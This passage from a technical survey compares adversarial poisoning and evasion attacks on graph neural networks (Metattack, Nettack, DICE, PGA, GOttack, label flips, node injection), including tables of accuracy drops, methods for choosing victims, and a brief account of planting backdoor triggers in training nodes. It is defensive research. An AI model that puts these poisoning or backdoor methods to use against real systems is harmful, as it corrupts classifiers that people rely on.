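| | 10% | 29.7% | 38.6% |
| PolBlogs (6.4%) | 1% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| | 5% | 11.2% | 22.5% |
| | 10% | 14.4% | 26.1% |

When 1% of edges are changed, planned changes cause almost no more errors than random ones on the two citation graphs. At 10%, they cause more than twice as many on Cora-ML. The attack is weaker when it is planned without the full graph. When Zügner and Günnemann planned it using only a part of Cora-ML with 30% of the nodes, changing 10% of edges raised the error rate to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when they used the whole graph.

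With 5% of Citeseer's edges changed, the GCN and a second GNN, the column network, were both less accurate than logistic regression using only the papers' words. The links, which had helped before the attack, now lowered accuracy. They had only helped the GCN a little, however. Logistic regression scored above the column network's post-attack accuracy of 67.8%, and the GCN had started at 71.5%, so the graph had added less than four points to the GCN's accuracy.

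A further test separated the two parts of the formula for $g_{uv}$. Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of weights on clean Cora-ML and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed, then ran each on both graphs. The clean weights scored 85% on the clean graph and 83% on the altered one. The poisoned weights scored 52% on the clean graph and slightly less on the altered one. Nearly all the damage therefore came from training on the altered graph rather than from running the model on it.

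An attack that drops the second part of the formula confirms this. With a budget of 5% of edges, it raised the error rate on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 17.2% and had no effect on Citeseer.

These results are for attacks on overall accuracy. An attacker who wants one particular node misclassified can often succeed without changing the weights, as the single-edge test below shows.

### How far labels alone take an attacker

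For each change, DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") chooses at random whether to delete an edge within a class or add one between classes, then picks a random edge of that kind. In Zügner and Günnemann's tests, DICE was given the true label of every node, including the labels that Metattack had to predict.

DICE gains very little from that knowledge on the citation graphs. In Peng and Xu's test, DICE and random changes were within 0.6 points of each other on Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML, and on Cora the random changes did slightly more harm. DICE did clearly more harm only on PolBlogs, where it caused a loss of 6.3 points, compared with 3.5 for random changes.

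The number of classes probably explains this. With seven classes, most randomly added edges already join nodes of different classes, so requiring this changes little. PolBlogs has two classes, and only about half of its random additions would join different ones. It also has no node features, so the model has only the links to go on.

Metattack mostly makes the same kinds of changes as DICE. On Cora-ML, 71% of its changes were added links between classes and 15% were deleted links within a class, so 87% would have satisfied DICE's rule. Yet at the same 5% budget, Metattack added 7.9 points to the error rate and DICE added 1.4. The difference comes from which pairs of nodes Metattack chooses to link or unlink. Zügner and Günnemann compared the added links with ordinary ones by path length, centrality and number of links, and found no clear distinction.

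### All the changes on one victim

Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues described earlier, spoils one prediction at a time and avoids the inner problem altogether. It trains the same kind of surrogate once on the clean graph and keeps the weights $W$ fixed. The surrogate's scores for victim $v$ are row $v$ of $S^2XW$, with $S$ and $X$ as in the SGC formula. Nettack looks for the change that most increases

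$$\max_{c \ne c_{\text{old}}}\,[S^2XW]_{v,c} - [S^2XW]_{v,c_{\text{old}}}$$

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the original one. Once this is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the victim. Because the surrogate is so simple, Nettack can compute the exact effect of each permitted flip cheaply, make the best one, and repeat. Zügner and colleagues found that gradients, which describe a tiny change in a link's strength, often misjudge the effect of adding or removing it entirely, sometimes even in direction.

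The random baseline, RND, links the victim to random nodes of other classes. On Citeseer the GCN classified 88% of victims correctly before any attack, 60% after RND and 2% after Nettack. On PolBlogs the figures were 93%, 36% and 6%. A gradient-based attack did less harm on PolBlogs than the random links, leaving 41% of victims correctly classified.

RND succeeds where random changes to whole graphs have little effect because it changes far more links at its victim. The limit is two more changes than the victim has links, so an average node in Cora-ML, with 5.7 links, can receive about 8 changes, or only 0.1% of the graph's edges. Spreading changes to 5% of all edges over the graph affects about 0.3 links per node. Much of the harm in a targeted attack therefore comes from concentrating changes on one node, even without planning which links to add.

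*Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) made a similar comparison on DeepWalk, an older method that describes each node by the nodes that random walks from it tend to visit. When the attacker could make three more changes than the target node had links, planned changes caused 78% of Cora's nodes to be misclassified, compared with 34% for random changes. Random changes never succeeded on the best-connected nodes.

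### Adding a link versus deleting one

About 81% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML added links. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) directly compared adding links with deleting them. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues behind the influence-ranked deletions.) They trained a GCN once, then targeted each node in turn, trying every possible addition or deletion of a single link to that node. The table gives the share of nodes whose predicted class could be altered by at least one such change.

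| | Adding one link | Deleting one link | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.6% | 14.3% | 79.6% |
| Citeseer | 84.7% | 13.8% | 84.7% |

Any node that was vulnerable to a deletion was also vulnerable to an addition, so allowing deletions as well as additions did not increase the number of vulnerable nodes. The test measures evasion rather than poisoning, because the model's weights stay fixed. It tries every allowed change, so the result doesn't depend on how effective a particular attack method is.

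Part of the gap between adding and deleting links comes from the number of options. The average node in the paper's version of Cora has about four links to delete and almost 2,500 to add. The table compares the best deletion with the best addition, so it doesn't measure the effect of a typical addition.

The rest follows from how averages work. Suppose a node's representation is the mean $m$ of $n$ numbers, its own and its neighbours'. Deleting a neighbour with value $x$ or adding one with value $y$ shifts the mean by

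$$\frac{m - x}{n - 1} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{y - m}{n + 1}$$

Deleting $x$ has a larger effect than adding $y$ if both are the same distance from the mean. But $x$ has to be one of the existing neighbours, which tend to resemble the node, while $y$ can come from anywhere in the graph.

Suppose a model averages a node's value with those of its neighbours and assigns the node to another class if the mean is above 5. A node with the value 4 and neighbours with 3, 4, 4 and 5 has a mean of 4. Deleting the 3 raises the mean to 4.25, but deletions alone can't raise it above 5, because a mean can't exceed the largest value in it. Adding one neighbour with the value 12 raises the mean to 5.33, which changes the node's class.

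Chen and colleagues (2021) express this through the breakdown point, a measure from robust statistics of the smallest share of false inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$ for a mean over $n$ values, because one extreme false value is enough, and one half for a median. Deleting values can't push a mean arbitrarily far. Real features don't take infinite values, but the test suggests that an ordinary paper on a different topic is usually different enough.

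The same asymmetry appears in poisoning. On PolBlogs, Bojchevski and Günnemann added 6% more edges and reduced DeepWalk's classification score by over 23%, while removing edges did less. But when the task was to predict missing links in Cora, removing edges did more harm than adding them, probably because the model predicts missing links from the existing ones.

Attacks that can only delete edges are therefore weaker tests of how a GNN handles its links. Even if an attacker deletes every edge, the GNN can still classify nodes by their features. To push accuracy below that features-only level with deletions alone, the attacker must remove helpful links and leave misleading ones, and a graph with high homophily has few misleading links. Metattack got below that level on Citeseer with 5% of edges by creating misleading links. Bojchevski and Günnemann removed chosen edges from Cora and retrained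 several models. The GCN's score fell by 3.3% with 250 edges removed and by 2.3% with 500.

Deleting nodes has the same limitation with messages, but it can also remove scarce labels. This may be why deleting 14 labelled papers from Cora could lower the GCN's score by over 20 points. A model that withstands the deletion of chosen nodes could still fail when an attacker adds a few well-placed links.

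### Planned label flips

A false label does more harm than a missing one because it changes the gradient of the training loss more. If the model gives a node's correct label a probability of 0.99, deleting the label removes a gradient of only 0.01 on that label's score. Changing the label replaces it with a gradient of 0.99 in the opposite direction, a total change of 1. The total is 1 whatever the model's confidence, so mislabeling a node that the model already fits well may be very harmful even if deleting it would be harmless.

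In the earlier six-node example, deleting a1 caused no errors. If a1 instead stays in the graph but is labeled B, the mean of class B drops from 8 to 6, the boundary moves from 5 to 4, and the model misclassifies s. Flipping a2's label has the same effect, while flipping the label of b1 or b2 does no harm. Accuracy averages 75% after a random flip and is 50% after the worst one.

An attacker can choose which labels to change and what to change them to. The second choice can matter even without the first. In *NoisyGL*, when each label had a 40% chance of being flipped, pair noise lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 14 points more than uniform noise did.

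An attacker who also chose which nodes to relabel could change far fewer labels. In Cora, changing 11 of one class's 20 training labels (8% of all training labels) to the same wrong class would give most of that class's labelled papers the same wrong label. Random flips at a similar rate spread over all seven classes, about two in each, and lowered accuracy by around two points in *NoisyGL*. The planned example is based on counting labels, not on a measured attack.

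### Features and injected nodes

Changing features alone does less than changing links. In Nettack's surrogate, flipping word $i$ of node $u$ changes the lead of wrong class $c$ over the original class by

$$\pm\,[S^2]_{vu}\,\big(W_{ic} - W_{i c_{\text{old}}}\big)$$

which is the weight of node $u$ in the victim's representation times the difference that one word makes. An added link brings in all of the new neighbour's words at once. Zügner and colleagues found that changes to links moved the surrogate more than changes to words, though combining the two worked best and needed only about three changes per victim. They allowed Nettack to add a word only if it often occurs alongside the paper's existing words. Without that rule it chose conspicuous ones, such as "david" for papers on neural networks.

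Changing both edges and features didn't help attacks on overall accuracy. Zügner and Günnemann let Metattack choose between the two on Citeseer, with a budget equal to 10% of the edges. The GCN's error rate reached 37.2%, compared with 38.6% when Metattack changed only edges. They point out that counting one changed word in a node's features the same as one changed edge favours edge changes.

Node injection adds new nodes and leaves existing records unchanged, so an attacker who can open accounts but can't edit other people's can use it. Such an attacker can still add edges, which does more harm than removing them. NIPA, a node injection poisoning attack from 2019, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program chooses which existing nodes to link to the injected nodes and what labels to give the injected nodes, and it is rewarded when a classifier's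 errors increase.

### Better use of the same budget

Later attacks use Metattack's procedure with a different loss. Metattack uses the ordinary training loss, $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the presumed correct class. The absolute values of this loss's gradient with respect to the model's class scores sum to $2(1-q)$, which is largest for nodes that the model already confidently misclassifies. Metattack therefore directs changes at these nodes, even though making the model more wrong about them doesn't lower its accuracy further.

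GraD, a method from 2023, uses $-q$ instead, so the gradient becomes $2q(1-q)$. For a node at $q = 0.05$, which is already misclassified, the gradient is 0.095 instead of 1.9. It is largest at $q = 0.5$, where one more false link might change the prediction. In the table at the start of this section, this change alone lowers the GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 68.3% to 60.5%.

MetaDist replaces the presumed labels with the full probabilities of a "teacher" model, and tries to increase the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher and the model trained on the altered graph. This measure of disagreement also concentrates on undecided nodes but gives a stronger signal there. MetaDist also adjusts the teacher's weights slightly after each flip to keep its probabilities up to date as the graph changes. When Peng and Xu used the ordinary form of the divergence instead, accuracy on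 Citeseer rose from 57.6% to 67.4%, so most of the attack's gain depends on using the reverse form.

The largest losses occur when the surrogate and the real model share a design. Peng and Xu planned every attack on a GCN. When the owner also trained a GCN, it lost 15.5 points on Cora and 14.6 on Citeseer under MetaDist. A graph attention network lost only 5.8 and 6.7. Random changes on Cora lowered the attention network's result by 1.3 points, so planned changes still did more damage, but their advantage was much smaller.

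### Features from language models

Most of these results come from models that describe a paper by the words it contains. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, instead tested GNNs whose features come from language models, which turn a node's text into numbers that reflect its meaning. They combined eight ways of producing such features with three GNN designs, and compared these features with simple word-based ones. The graphs were Cora, PubMed, part of an Amazon product network, and part of a citation network of computer science papers from 2023 onwards.

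The table shows a GCN's accuracy before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. E5-Large is a small language model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned, and LLaMA-2 is a larger, general-purpose one. The accuracies before the attack were calculated from the relative drops that Ma and colleagues report.

| Features | Cora | PubMed | Products | Papers from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 81.0% → 74.6% | 86.2% → 74.1% | 66.0% → 63.8% | 57.7% → 51.0% |
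| LLaMA-2 | 81.6% → 77.4% | 87.9% → 73.1% | 83.7% → 81.8% | 71.5% → 64.8% |
| E5-Large | 84.4% → 80.6% | 93.1% → 84.7% | 85.0% → 83.2% | 73.1% → 70.0% |

E5-Large loses less accuracy than the word-based features on every graph. LLaMA-2 loses more than they do on PubMed and the same amount on the recent papers, so language-model features don't guarantee robustness. Much of their advantage comes from having higher accuracy before the attack.

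The damage also depends on the GNN. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours' average, lost 0.2 points on PubMed with E5-Large features, compared with 8.4 for the GCN. When a node's own text is nearly enough to determine its class, false neighbours can do little harm if the model keeps the two separate.

However, Metattack seems unusually weak in this test. It lowered the word-based GCN's accuracy on Cora by 6.4 points when changing 20% of the edges, while in Peng and Xu's test it lowered accuracy by 7.5 points with 5%. Stronger attacks might narrow the advantage. DICE is the closest of the six structural attacks to a random baseline, but Ma and colleagues let it change up to 40% of the edges, twice Metattack's limit. At 40%, it did more harm than Metattack on Cora, reducing accuracy to 68.6% for the word-based GCN and 76.3% for the E5-Large version.

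Attackers can also rewrite the text. The strongest text attack, MAYA, paraphrases sentences to mislead a language model while keeping their meaning. Used alone, it usually did less harm than the structural attacks. On PubMed it lowered the word-based GCN's accuracy by 0.7 points and the E5-Large version's by 4.3. Adding MAYA to Metattack lowered the E5-Large version's accuracy from 84.7% to 77.1%, but the word-based version's only from 74.1% to 73.4%. The language model made the GCN less dependent on links between papers but more sensitive to the papers' wording.

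## How do attackers select the nodes to poison?

An attacker has to choose which nodes to alter and which victim nodes to target. To spoil one prediction, they do best to alter a neighbour of the victim that has few other links, because a GCN gives such a neighbour a large weight. To lower accuracy across the whole graph, they need to alter nodes that reach many victims. The easiest victims are nodes with few links and low-confidence predictions.

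Most of the tests below measure evasion. Only the tests of the margin-weighted attack and GOttack, and part of the test of partial attacks, measure poisoning.

### Scoring nodes by their position

An attacker who can see only the graph can rank nodes by centrality. The simplest measure is degree, the number of links a node has, which takes almost no computation. Betweenness measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a node, and it is slow to compute on large graphs. PageRank scores a node by how much time a walker would spend there while following random links and occasionally jumping to a random node.

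Ma, Ding and Mei, in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, derived a similar score from the way a GCN works. It also uses random walks, but short ones:

$$I_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} [M^L]_{ji}$$

At each step, a walker at node $j$ stays put or moves to one of its neighbours, with each option equally likely. The matrix $M$ contains these probabilities, and $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk of $L$ steps from $j$ ends at $i$. If one walker starts at every node, $I_i$ is the expected number of walkers at $i$ after $L$ steps.

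In a graph with one hub and four leaves, one walker starts at each node and takes one step. A walker on a leaf has a one in two chance of moving to the hub, and the hub's walker has a one in five chance of staying there. The hub therefore scores 2.2, while each leaf scores 0.7.

The score is linked to gradients, which an attacker normally needs the model to compute. Suppose each layer takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours. A small change to node $i$'s features then reaches node $j$ along every path of $L$ steps between them, and is multiplied at each step by the weight of that link. These contributions sum to $[M^L]_{ji}$. The trained weights and non-linear steps also matter, but Ma, Ding and Mei showed that, under simplifying assumptions, their expected effect is the same for every node. The attacker can therefore rank the nodes by their expected effect on the loss without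 seeing the model, its predictions or any labels.

### Avoiding nodes that reach the same victims

The score predicted the loss well but the number of errors poorly. When Ma, Ding and Mei strengthened the changes to the selected nodes, the GCN's loss on Citeseer kept rising almost linearly, but its accuracy soon stopped falling. Several high-scoring nodes may affect the model's predictions for the same nodes, and making the model more wrong about a node it already misclassifies increases the loss without adding an error.

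For each node, their correction lists the 30 nodes where a four-step walk from that node is most likely to end. These are the nodes best placed to influence it. The attacker picks the node that appears on the most lists, discards those lists, rules out the picked node's direct neighbours, and repeats. Each new pick therefore has to reach victims that the earlier picks didn't.

Suppose an attacker can alter two of three nodes, P, Q and R. Altering P would spoil 10 predictions. Altering Q would spoil 9, but 8 of those are among P's 10. Altering R would spoil 5 that neither P nor Q affects. Altering P and R would therefore spoil 15 predictions, compared with 11 for P and Q, the two nodes that spoil the most individually.

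Ma, Ding and Mei tested the rankings by altering 1% of the nodes, about 27 on Cora. The attacker could not select from the best-connected 10%, which represented celebrity accounts. They made the same small change to the features of every selected node. The table shows accuracy, averaged over 40 random splits of the data, for a GCN and for JK-Net, a seven-layer GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers.

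| Nodes altered | GCN, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PubMed | JK-Net, Cora | JK-Net, Citeseer | JK-Net, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 75.1% | 85.7% | 86.2% | 72.9% | 85.8% |
| Random | 81.3% | 71.3% | 82.0% | 68.8% | 60.8% | 75.9% |
| Highest degree | 78.2% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 60.7% | 52.5% | 63.4% |
| Highest betweenness | 79.7% | 68.9% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 53.5% | 67.1% |
| Highest PageRank | 79.4% | 70.1% | 80.3% | 71.6% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
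| Random-walk score | 79.5% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 71.2% | 60.8% | 70.7% |
| Corrected score | 78.5% | 65.1% | 77.3% | 52.7% | 46.6% | 62.1% |

The corrected score does 2.8 to 6.2 points more damage than random selection on the GCN, and about 14 to 16 points more on JK-Net. The correction matters more than the random-walk score itself. Without it, the score does no better than random selection on two of the three graphs for JK-Net, and selecting nodes by degree does more damage on all three.

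Every ranking is less effective when the attacker cannot choose from the best-connected 30% of nodes, rather than the best-connected 10%. On Cora, PageRank then does no more damage to the GCN than random selection, and the corrected score does only 1.9 points more damage than random selection.

Degree is more useful for choosing which nodes to alter than which to delete, where removing the best-connected nodes did little more damage than removing random ones. Deleting a hub takes away one message from each of its neighbours, and messages from their other neighbours can often make up for the loss. Altering the hub's features sends false information to every node connected to it.

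The test used more information about the model than the ranking did. Ma, Ding and Mei used the model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which 2% of features to change and in which direction. They meant this to stand in for an attacker's knowledge of the subject, but a real attacker might guess less well.

### One altered node

Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, let the attacker alter only one node. For each victim, they picked a node within the model's reach and changed its features step by step, following the gradient of the victim's loss. On Cora they could change at most 1% of the 1,433 words, about 14. They restored the graph before attacking the next victim, so the accuracies below summarise many separate attacks and don't show that one altered node can spoil hundreds of predictions at once.

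The attacker node was chosen at random or by one of two rules. Gradient ranking picks the node whose features most steeply affect the victim's loss, which requires the model or a good copy of it. The other rule picks the victim's neighbour with the fewest links, which requires only the graph. The table gives a GCN's accuracy. The Twitter dataset is a network of users, some of whom post hateful content.

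| Altered node | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Random, within reach | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| Random, not a direct neighbour | 76.5% | 61.2% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| Steepest gradient | 64.4% | 37.5% | 68.5% | 53.9% |
| Neighbour with fewest links | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| The victim itself | 53.4% | 23.4% | 46.3% | 80.1% |

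Averaged over the four graphs, attacking a random node lowers accuracy by 9.4 points, while attacking the neighbour with the fewest links lowers it by 24.8. Finkelshtein and colleagues report a loss of about 7 points for a random node in their introduction and 11 in their results, but the table supports a figure between the two.

Part of the gain comes from the chosen node being next to the victim. An attacker using the fewest-links rule always picks a direct neighbour, while a randomly chosen node may be two links away. Finkelshtein and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen direct neighbours, so the separate effect of having few links is unknown.

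The simple rule works better than the gradient on the three citation networks. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and Finkelshtein and colleagues suggest that one gradient step can't distinguish between several harmful candidates when the attack takes many steps.

On Twitter, altering a chosen neighbour does more damage than altering the victim. The weights in a GCN may explain this. The average Twitter user has about 46 links. In one layer, a node with 45 links gives its own features a weight of $1/46$, or 0.02, but gives those of a neighbour with no other links a weight of $1/\sqrt{92}$, or 0.10. However, the Twitter results for the two chosen nodes vary a lot, with standard deviations of 10 to 11 points.

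Selection matters even more when the attacker changes a link. When the attacker controlled a random node and could add or remove one of its links, accuracy on Cora fell to 70.5%. When the attacker could add or remove any one link in the graph, accuracy fell to 29.7%. On Citeseer, accuracy fell to 48.2% and 11.9%, respectively. With the whole graph to choose from, the attacker could link the victim directly to whichever node would do the most harm.

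### Choosing easy victims

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy can make fewer changes by targeting nodes that are easy to get misclassified. Attackers usually measure this with the classification margin, which is the model's score for a node's correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means the model already misclassifies the node, and a small positive margin means a slight change may be enough to cause a misclassification. Attackers who don't know the correct label use the class that a surrogate model predicts.

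Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, attacked a GCN, recorded which of its correct predictions changed, and tried to predict these changes from each node's margin, degree, PageRank, eigenvector centrality (which gives more weight to links to important nodes) and clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are linked to one another). Margin and degree were the best predictors in most cases, and nodes with small values of both were the most vulnerable.

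The comparison does not separate nodes that survived because they were robust from nodes that survived because the attack did not target them, so the predictors of survival partly describe how the attack selects nodes.

PGA is a partial attack, which concentrates its budget on some of the nodes. It trains a surrogate model on the known labels and discards potential victims that the surrogate has probably misclassified already, that have many links, or that have large margins. For each remaining victim, it looks for nodes in the victim's second most likely class, since a link to one of them should push the prediction toward that class. It then computes the attack loss on only the selected victims and flips the edges with the largest gradients.

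PGA does select fragile nodes. It chose 276 victims on Cora. When Zhu and colleagues attacked each one separately, the attacks on 229 of them succeeded with one false link, and the attacks on the other 47 took two.

They also ran the attack with different rules for picking victims. The table gives a GCN's accuracy after changes to 5% of the edges.

| Changes and victims | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
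|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 82.0% | 71.5% | 82.9% | 79.2% |
| Random changes | 81.2% | 71.0% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| Planned, random victims | 70.0% | 63.4% | 67.4% | 44.6% |
| Planned, small margins | 67.6% | 63.4% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| Planned, low degree | 68.3% | 61.6% | 63.8% | 30.7% |
| Planned, full selection | 66.3% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 30.0% |

Planning the changes while picking victims at random accounts for 70 to 77% of the gap between PGA and random changes. Choosing the victims adds 2 to 5 points on three of the graphs and about 15 on PubMed. A bad choice of victims weakens the attack more than a good choice strengthens it. On Cora, the GCN keeps 75.5% accuracy when the attack targets robust nodes, 5.5 points more than when it targets random ones.

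PGA was faster than the older methods in most cases. On PubMed, one older method took more than 30 minutes and another took four hours, because they considered every possible edge.

Zhu and colleagues then tested poisoning by retraining models on the altered graphs. The GCN's accuracy barely changed from the evasion results, at 65.9% on Cora, 60.2% on Citeseer, 62.4% on Cora-ML and 30.2% on PubMed. They compared chosen victims with random ones only for evasion, so the gain from choosing victims in a poisoning attack is unknown.

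That gain can also disappear against a model defended by GNNGuard, which gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes. When Zhu and colleagues retrained the defended model on the altered PubMed graphs, its accuracy was 61.1% under PGA but 53.5% under PRBCD, which has no separate step for selecting victims.

The choice of victims also affects how strong an attack appears in a benchmark. A common procedure, which began with Nettack, is to attack 10 nodes with large classification margins, 10 with small ones and 20 chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues argue that this leaves out well-connected nodes, so they added the 10 nodes with the highest degree and the 10 with the lowest, and cut the random nodes to 10. On the citation networks, their seven attacks made undefended models misclassify only 5 to 28% of the high-degree victims after retraining. An attack tested mostly on poorly connected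 nodes will therefore seem stronger than it would be against well-connected ones.

### Weighting victims while the attack runs

Selecting victims once, before the attack starts, ignores how each change affects the rest of the graph. A node with a large margin may become vulnerable, and one with a small margin may fall early and need no further attention. Han, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, dealt with this by adding weights to Metattack's loss and updating them as the attack proceeds. For a node $v$ with margin $\varphi(v)$, the weight is

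$$w(v) = \alpha\, e^{-\beta\varphi(v)^2}$$

On Cora and Citeseer, the attack uses $\beta = 1$, with $\alpha = 4.5$ for positive margins and $\alpha = 1$ for negative ones. A node that the model classifies correctly by a margin of 0.2 gets a weight of 4.3. The weight falls to 1.7 at a margin of 1 and to 0.08 at a margin of 2. A node misclassified by a margin of 1 gets a weight of 0.37. The attack therefore concentrates on nodes that the model still classifies correctly but that are close to the decision boundary, much as GraD does by changing the shape of the loss.

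In their poisoning test, Han and colleagues altered the graph's edges, then trained a GCN on the altered graph with labels on 10% of the nodes. They repeated each experiment ten times. They did not include a purely random baseline, and DICE is the closest to one.

| Attack | Cora, 5% of edges | Cora, 10% | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 10% | PolBlogs, 5% | PolBlogs, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
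| None | 84.6% | 84.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| DICE | 82.8% | 81.9% | 72.3% | 71.6% | 86.5% | 80.7% |
| Metattack | 76.6% | 67.0% | 71.5% | 66.2% | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| Metattack with margin weights | 67.0% | 56.3% | 62.6% | 53.2% | 76.6% | 69.4% |

Margin weights add 9 to 13 points of damage on the citation networks but less than one on PolBlogs. They add very little computing time, since the attack took under two minutes on Cora with or without them. An earlier scheme weighted nodes by the number of changes they could provably withstand. It took about 23 hours on Cora and, with 5% of edges changed, left accuracy at 75.8%, compared with 67.0% for margin weights.

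These gains may slightly overstate what an attacker could achieve. Han and colleagues searched for the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that did the most damage, which an attacker without the hidden labels couldn't measure directly. When they reused those values with a different loss, Carlini–Wagner, the gains at 5% fell to 3.1 points on Cora and 3.6 on Citeseer. At 10% on Citeseer, the weighted version did 1.1 points less damage than the unweighted one.

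### GOttack and positions in small subgraphs

GOttack, a poisoning attack from 2025, chooses which nodes to link to a victim by their positions in small subgraphs. These subgraphs, called graphlets, have up to five connected nodes, and the different positions within them are called orbits. In a chain of five nodes, for example, the two ends share an orbit, their neighbours share another, and the middle node has its own. A node in a real graph belongs to many overlapping graphlets, so GOttack counts how often each node occupies each orbit and groups nodes by their most frequent orbits.

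GOttack's preferred nodes mostly sit at the end of a five-node chain or the long arm of a fork. These nodes tend to lie on the periphery of the graph. GOttack argues that a random walk from the victim takes a long time to reach them, so a link to one connects the victim to a remote part of the graph. This argument shows that the nodes are remote, but experiments are needed to show how linking to them affects predictions. The attack still uses a surrogate model to plan its changes.

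When GOttack's designers tested it on Cora with one changed edge per victim, it made a GCN misclassify 41% of the victims, compared with 34% for Nettack and 2% for a random change. Restricting the attack to any of three other orbit groups gave 32 to 37%. So most of GOttack's advantage over random changes doesn't depend on the orbit group it normally targets, which adds only 4 to 9 points.

GOttack's advantage over Nettack disappeared in a later benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, who include all four of GOttack's designers. They again allowed one change per victim and retrained the GCN. GOttack caused the GCN to misclassify 33.3% of the victims on Cora, 34.3% on Citeseer and 35.6% on PubMed, compared with 33.5%, 36.4% and 34.1% for Nettack. The two attacks' results are indistinguishable because the standard deviations are as high as 8 points.

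On Squirrel, a graph where linked nodes often have different labels, GOttack reached only 13.6%, compared with 70.3% for PRBCD. Its preference for remote nodes seems to depend on homophily, because adding a neighbour from another class changes little when a victim's neighbours already belong to other classes. Counting orbits also takes a lot of computation on large graphs. On a citation network with 169,343 nodes, Ngo and colleagues could fully evaluate only three attacks within their 120-hour limit, and neither GOttack nor Nettack was among them.

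### Which nodes do optimised attacks pick?

Attacks that don't count orbits often pick the same nodes as GOttack. GOttack's preferred group contains 24% of the nodes in Cora, but it accounted for 60% of the nodes that FGA picked for its first change and 51% of those that SGA picked. Both are gradient attacks. The pattern is less consistent on Citeseer, where the group contains 22% of the nodes and accounted for 37% of SGA's first picks but only 20% of FGA's.

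Fang, Yang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, explain why poorly connected nodes make good false neighbours. They score a new link from victim $u$ to node $v$ as

$$\frac{\text{DIS}(u,v)}{\sqrt{|N_v|+1}}$$

$\text{DIS}(u,v)$ measures how much a surrogate GCN's class probabilities differ between $u$ and $v$, and $|N_v|$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours, including $v$ itself. A high score means that $v$'s information is very different from $u$'s and that the GCN will weight it heavily.

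Choosing the highest-scoring links by score alone, and adding enough to double each victim's number of links, made a GCN misclassify 75% of the victims on Cora, 62% on Citeseer and 91% on PubMed. The figures for Nettack were 90%, 83% and 97%. This was an evasion test with no random baseline.

Fang and colleagues then used the score only to shortlist nodes, and picked the ones that actually lowered the surrogate's confidence the most. On Cora, none of the nodes picked this way shared the victim's class. About 31% came from the class that the model considered second most likely, compared with about 17% if the attack had chosen evenly among the six wrong classes. On PubMed, which has only two wrong classes, the share was 89%. A link to the second most likely class is therefore a good default, but on Cora most of the best links went to other classes.

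Ngo and colleagues built a baseline that needs no surrogate model and picks nodes using only their degree and features. With one change per victim on Cora, it caused 15.5% of the victims to be misclassified after retraining, compared with 33.5% for Nettack. Defences narrowed the gap. Against GNNGuard, the rates were 6.9% for the baseline and 7.5% for Nettack. The baseline was the strongest attack in 18 of the 45 poisoning settings with defended models on citation networks.

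These patterns come from attacks on one victim at a time. They don't fully apply to Metattack, whose added links showed no clear difference from ordinary ones in path length, centrality or number of links per node. An attacker targeting the whole graph has to balance a large effect on each victim against reaching many victims, and different nodes suit each goal.

Attackers who poison a graph also have reason to prefer nodes close to labelled ones. As with a deletion, changing a link too far from every labelled node does not change a GCN's trained weights. An attack that works mainly through the weights, such as Metattack, therefore has to make its changes near labelled nodes. PubMed has only 60 labelled nodes under the usual split, which probably rules out much of the graph.

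### Nodes that carry a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead selects training nodes to attach a trigger to, such as a small group of extra nodes, and makes sure that those training nodes carry the label the attacker wants. If the model learns to associate the trigger with that label, attaching the same trigger to another node later should produce the label. Until then, the model is supposed to work normally.

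The nodes that do the most damage when altered are poor carriers for the trigger. A hub would spread the trigger's features to many ordinary nodes and could lower accuracy enough for the owner to notice. Carriers must also be labelled training nodes, because the model can't learn from an unlabelled node which label goes with the trigger. They also need to be varied enough for the model to learn the trigger itself and not some other feature they share.

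### Why greedy picking can miss the best set

Nearly all these methods are greedy, meaning that the attacker picks the best single change, then the best one to add to it, and so on, because trying every combination would take far too long. This can miss the best combination. Suppose there are six victims and the attacker may alter two nodes. Altering A spoils victims 1, 2, 4 and 5, altering B spoils 1, 2 and 3, and altering C spoils 4, 5 and 6. A greedy attacker starts with A and can then add only one more victim, for a total of five, while altering B and C would spoil all six.

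Greedy picking achieves at least 63% of the best possible result when changes have diminishing returns, meaning that a node never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller part of that set. Ma, Ding and Mei proved that the number of errors approximately has this property if different victims are vulnerable to the same sets of altered nodes and if the changes are strong enough for one altered node to have the effect of several.

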